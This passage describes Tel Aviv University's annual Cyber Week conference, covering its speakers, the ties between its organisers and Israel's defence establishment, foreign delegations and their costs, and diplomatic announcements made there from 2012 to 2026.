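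He argued that cyber weapons are cheaper than conventional ones, can copy themselves, and can be studied by other countries to learn how to make their own. Industrial systems would have to be rebuilt on secure software to protect them, and he thought many would remain exposed for 10 to 20 years in the meantime. He therefore wanted an international treaty to ban such weapons, and warned his Israeli audience that "this cyber boomerang might get back to you". He also mentioned his company's secure operating system, but said he was "not going to sell" it to them that day.

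The press coverage instead emphasised Kaspersky's comment to reporters at the conference that he feared "the end of the world as we know it", which both EE World Online and AFP carried. The AFP report, *Malware hunter Kaspersky warns of cyber war dangers* (Weizman, 2012), adds that he declined to speculate about Israel's involvement in Flame. He estimated that Flame had cost less than $100 million to develop and said that many countries could do the same. He was more cautious about Israel with reporters than he had been in his talk. The organisers invited him back in 2013 and printed the 2012 talk in their proceedings.

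Startups and investors come to Cyber Week to meet each other. JNS linked the 2025 edition to a record year in which Israeli cyber companies raised $4.4 billion in 130 funding rounds, according to YL Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies. American investors led 44 of the first-stage "seed" rounds and Israeli firms led 35. These totals help explain why investors attend, but they do not show that any of the deals began at the conference.

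### A meeting place for the cyber establishment?

In his preface to the proceedings, Ben-Israel called the Workshop "Israel's focal point" for academic cyber research, policy initiatives and gatherings of senior experts. The speaker lists support part of this claim, since the heads of the Bureau and later the Directorate have regularly spoken there, along with ministers and former heads of security agencies.

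Many of the speakers and session chairs, like Ben-Israel, have also worked in more than one of these fields. Uzi Arad, a former national security adviser to the prime minister, chaired a session in 2012. In 2013 Rear Admiral Ophir Shoham, the head of defence research, chaired another, and Yair Cohen, a retired brigadier general, represented Elbit on a panel chaired by a partner in the venture capital firm JVP. Naftali Bennett attended as economy minister in 2014 and as a former prime minister in 2025, when he argued that protecting infrastructure, AI models and public debate should be "a national mission".

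The Workshop's senior executive forum brought defence officials, politicians, business leaders and scholars together in working groups, which the organisers introduced at the 2013 conference. This is better evidence than a speaker list that they talked to one another.

Cyber Week is one of at least two large annual gatherings where these contacts take place. Netanyahu and Karadi have both given similar speeches at another, Cybertech. For everyday cooperation, the government chose Beersheba. Netanyahu explained in 2015 that it was putting its cyber headquarters and intelligence units there, beside Ben-Gurion University and a business park. He said he had taken the idea from the government laboratories he saw near his student home in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

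### Criticism of the university's defence ties

Peli's 2026 article objects to the university's work for the military and the arms industry. It is chiefly about DefenseTech Week, which has a more military audience than Cyber Week. According to Tel Aviv University's *DefenseTech Week* report, 26% of those attending in 2025 came from the military. But the same two centres organise both events, and arms makers have sponsored Cyber Week and spoken at it. Ben-Israel told the 2012 audience that nobody could deal with the cyber domain without discussing "its security roots".

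When Tel Aviv University announced the Blavatnik Center in 2014, it named the US Air Force, NATO and "top Israeli intelligence and defense agencies" among its partners, and said that the Workshop supplied reports to the defence minister and the army's chief of staff.

Joseph Klafter, then the university's president, defended such cooperation at the conference. In 2012 he argued that cyber conflict threatens the whole economy and that a country's strength in it depends on the people universities train, so the higher education budget should count as part of the security budget. In 2014 he called for closer links between universities, government and business to form a "unified front" against cyber threats. His argument is strongest for research that protects hospitals, banks and power stations, which civilians need as much as the army does, and weaker for the drones and robotic combat vehicles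 on DefenseTech Week's programme.

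## Who comes from abroad, and what for?

Foreign visitors come to Cyber Week to find suppliers, customers and investments, and to meet officials from other governments. Many travel in delegations, which Israeli ministries or foreign business groups arrange around the conference. Foreign cyber chiefs also speak at the event, and Israeli leaders have used their presence to propose closer cooperation.

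### The delegations of November 2026

Israeli ministries arranged 15 delegations for the 2026 edition, including groups from the United States, Germany, Kenya, Spain, South Korea, India and Vietnam, according to NEWSru.co.il. If all of the roughly 150 official guests belonged to a delegation, the groups averaged about ten people.

The outlet reported 15 countries in its headline but 15 delegations in its text. The number of countries could differ from the number of delegations, since the guests included investors from Texas and 14 security chiefs of American companies, who may have formed two separate American groups. Other guests represented the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and worked on science, technology and innovation policy.

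Much of the programme took place outside the conference. The guests were due to visit Israel's quantum computing centre and meet the Israel Innovation Authority, the national AI administration, technology companies, investors and research centres. They also attended conferences on cybersecurity, robotics and autonomous systems. The stated aims were to develop international cooperation in technology and increase export opportunities for Israeli products.

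The guest list suits the export aim well because security chiefs choose what their companies buy. The report came out during the conference, too early to show whether any of them bought anything.

### Joining a delegation

*Official Australasian Delegation to Israel Cyber Week and AI Week* (2025), Israel Trade Commission Australia's invitation for the original June 2026 dates, describes such a visit from the visitor's side. The commission, part of the Israeli embassy, recruited the group with the Trans-Tasman Business Circle, a business network, and planned an online information session for February 2026. The fee was available on request, and participants had to pay for their own flights and hotels.

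In return, participants would get tours of the startup pavilions, roundtables, introductions to Israeli companies and an economic briefing from the Economy Ministry. Earlier groups had met Gil Shwed, a co-founder of Check Point; Danny Gold, the brigadier general behind the Iron Dome missile defence system; and a former commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, who had since co-founded a security company. Past participants included the security chiefs of the retail group Wesfarmers and the power company EnergyAustralia, and the acting commander of an Australian police force's cybercrime division.

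Foreign organisations also arrange their own delegations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby, announced a group of more than 50 executives from finance, technology, energy and other industries for that year's conference. Its brochure, *U.S. Chamber Delegation to Cyber Week*, gives a fee of $3,500 per person, without flights or hotels. The visit was to start in Beersheba, with briefings from the national cyber emergency team and the army's computing directorate. The schedule also included lunch with YL Ventures, company visits and the main plenary.

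For a larger role, companies could pay the Chamber $10,000 to lead a panel discussion at the conference or $20,000 to co-host a private dinner. The suggested dinner guests included the US and French government delegations.

The Chamber also wanted its members to meet other foreign visitors. Its brochure lists 33 officials, from 22 countries and the European Union, with whom it was requesting meetings. Its announcement two days before the trip named seven of those countries: Britain, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and Italy. The brochure also quotes Chris Krebs, a former director of the US civilian cyber agency CISA, calling Cyber Week "where I go to meet my peers". The Chamber chose that quotation to sell places, but its long list of requests suggests that it also saw the conference as a convenient way to meet officials from many governments at once.

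The results are harder to trace. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Delegation to Israel's 12th Annual Cyber Week*, a short account of the trip, repeats the brochure's highlights and mentions no deals.

### Foreign officials on stage

None of the speakers in 2012 was a foreign official. The 2013 programme included one, Lim Chuan Poh, who chaired Singapore's National Infocomm Security Committee and spoke about his country's approach to cybersecurity. It also included two former White House officials, Richard Clarke and Melissa Hathaway, who by then ran consultancies.

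Hathaway argued that governments measure the benefits of going online but not the costs. Countries compare their broadband speeds and prices, she said, and expect digital technology to add 4–10% to economic output. In her speech, published in the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's proceedings, she tried to subtract the losses. Britain had reported a gain of 4% of GDP from digital services and a loss of at least 3% to online crime and fraud. She called the unmeasured cost of securing the systems "x" and concluded that 4 − 3 − x was "probably negative". For the Netherlands, she gave a gain of 2% and a loss of at least 2%, which left no net gain even before the cost of security.

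The British result is negative only if x is more than 1% of GDP, and Hathaway did not estimate x. The Dutch figures support her better, but her practical proposal does not depend on either calculation. She wanted an index of countries' "readiness" that would count losses as well as gains, so that governments would treat security as part of economic policy.

She also divided hostile activity online into six kinds: political activism, organised crime, theft of intellectual property, espionage, disruption of services and destruction of property. She said Americans tended to discuss theft of company secrets and espionage together, which made an international agreement difficult because many states, including the United States, would not give up spying. Treating the two separately would leave room for a deal on theft of company secrets alone.

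Foreign officials were much more prominent by 2021. The cyber heads of the United States, Britain, Germany, Singapore and the Czech Republic took part, according to the press release *Israel's 11th Annual Cyber Week Conference Highlights Record Cyber Funding* (TMCnet, 2021). The Chamber's brochure lists 188 of 400 speakers (47%) as international, compared with 25% of the audience. These figures are probably from 2019, since the same page describes Cyber Week as in its ninth year.

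Lindy Cameron, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave her first international speech at Cyber Week, according to BICOM, a British organisation that promotes understanding of Israel. She described "operational collaboration" between the two countries' agencies, centred on exchanging threat reports and analysis.

Her speech of 28 June 2022 was less comfortable for some of her hosts because it dealt with commercial hacking tools, an industry in which Israeli companies are prominent. In the advance text quoted by Computer Weekly, Cameron argued that companies developing such tools must help control their sale, and that people must use them in a way that is "legal, responsible and proportionate". She also called for clearer international norms, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Computer Weekly connected the speech with the previous year's controversy over an Israeli malware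 developer, which Cameron did not mention directly. Her demands were milder than Kaspersky's, who had asked the 2012 audience for a treaty banning cyber weapons, but she headed an agency that works closely with its Israeli counterpart.

American officials have brought their own priorities too. In December 2025, Israeli speakers concentrated on threats to Israel, but Nick Andersen, the head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said the greatest threat to the United States came from China. According to JNS, he said China was establishing itself inside energy, cloud and telecommunications systems so that it could cause disruption in a crisis. He compared this with the persistent, hard-to-detect intrusions that Israel faces, and cited the similarity as a reason for closer cooperation.

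Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel, made a similar comparison on 11 November 2026, on a panel with Ya-Ping (Abby) Lee, who heads Taiwan's representative office in Tel Aviv. Huckabee said Taiwan reminded him of Israel because both were democracies that had developed valuable technologies. He urged the three countries to cooperate in protecting infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Ambassador Mike Huckabee*. Lee said the digital world had no borders, "only neighbors by values". Both speakers were already posted to Israel, so their presence shows diplomatic interest in the conference but not a willingness to travel to it.

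### Agreements and announcements

The most ambitious diplomatic proposal came in July 2021, when Prime Minister Naftali Bennett told the conference that Israel was setting up a "global network shield". Governments would use it to detect attacks in real time, warn one another and work on solutions together. Solomon (2021), in *Bennett*, a Times of Israel report, quotes him inviting "all like-minded good countries" to join.

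According to CTech's *Israel PM Bennett calls for global 'defense shield’ against cyber threats* (2021), Bennett said that Israel already had memoranda of understanding with other countries and that this plan went further. Such memoranda usually record an intention to cooperate and are rarely binding. JNS's *Israel to set up global network shield to fight cyberthreat* (2021) quotes him as saying that Israel had these earlier agreements with a dozen countries.

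Bennett left office in mid-2022. At that year's conference, Defence Minister Benny Gantz said that the "framework of cooperation" against Iran was expanding to cyber matters, according to Tel Aviv University's *Tackling a Worrying Rise in Cyber Crimes and Warfare*. The idea was similar to the shield, but his statement did not prove that the shield existed. In 2021 Bennett had wanted other countries to join the work from the start, but when he returned as a speaker in 2025, he promised that Israel would share its solutions with the world once it had found them.

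The United Arab Emirates established relations with Israel in 2020 under the Abraham Accords, a set of US-brokered agreements between Israel and Arab states. Its head of cybersecurity, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, later gave a keynote speech in the main plenary alongside Gaby Portnoy, who headed the National Cyber Directorate before Karadi. Their public appearance together was a sign of how far relations had come. *Head of UAE Cyber Security leads top delegation to Israel*, a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM, gives no date for the visit. Al Kuwaiti's delegation met investors and security chiefs, and toured laboratories and startups to look for joint projects and investments, but WAM does not mention any resulting agreement. Israel's ambassador to the Emirates described the visit as part of "ongoing collaboration".

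The United States and Israel had more formal ties by 2022. The Chamber's brochure mentions recent agreements between them on research, transport and ransomware, but does not link their signing to Cyber Week. It invites companies to pay $10,000 to sponsor a forum at the conference that would "showcase" this cooperation.

### War and boycotts

Foreign attendance fell sharply in 2024, most likely because of the Gaza war. But attendance figures don't show whether people stayed away because they had joined a boycott, their employer forbade the trip, or their airline cancelled the flight. They also don't show who declined an invitation to speak.

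Israel Trade, an official body, continued to recruit Australians and New Zealanders after the disrupted 2025 conference moved to December. NEWSru.co.il's partial list of countries that sent delegations in November 2026 includes neither Australia nor New Zealand.

It is also hard to tell whether visitors now come from different countries, because the lists from before the war and from 2026 cover different groups. The Chamber's brochure lists 12 "top countries" for the whole conference before the war, including Britain, France, Canada, Australia and Japan. NEWSru.co.il names seven countries for 2026, but only as examples of delegations that ministries arranged. None of those five is among the seven, while Kenya, South Korea and Vietnam are new. This could suggest a shift away from some of Israel's traditional partners, but the ministries choose where to recruit, so their guest list reflects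 Israel's export plans as well as foreign willingness to come.

Academic boycotts probably have a limited effect on the size of Cyber Week, because so few of its participants are academics, but they could affect who speaks and which research partnerships develop. Foreign researchers seemed to be returning to Israel in late 2026. Globes reported in October that the initiative MindIL had counted dozens of academic conferences in the week of Israel's election, with thousands of participants, after years without such gatherings of leading foreign researchers. In December, researchers from several American universities spoke even at DefenseTech Week, according to Peli.
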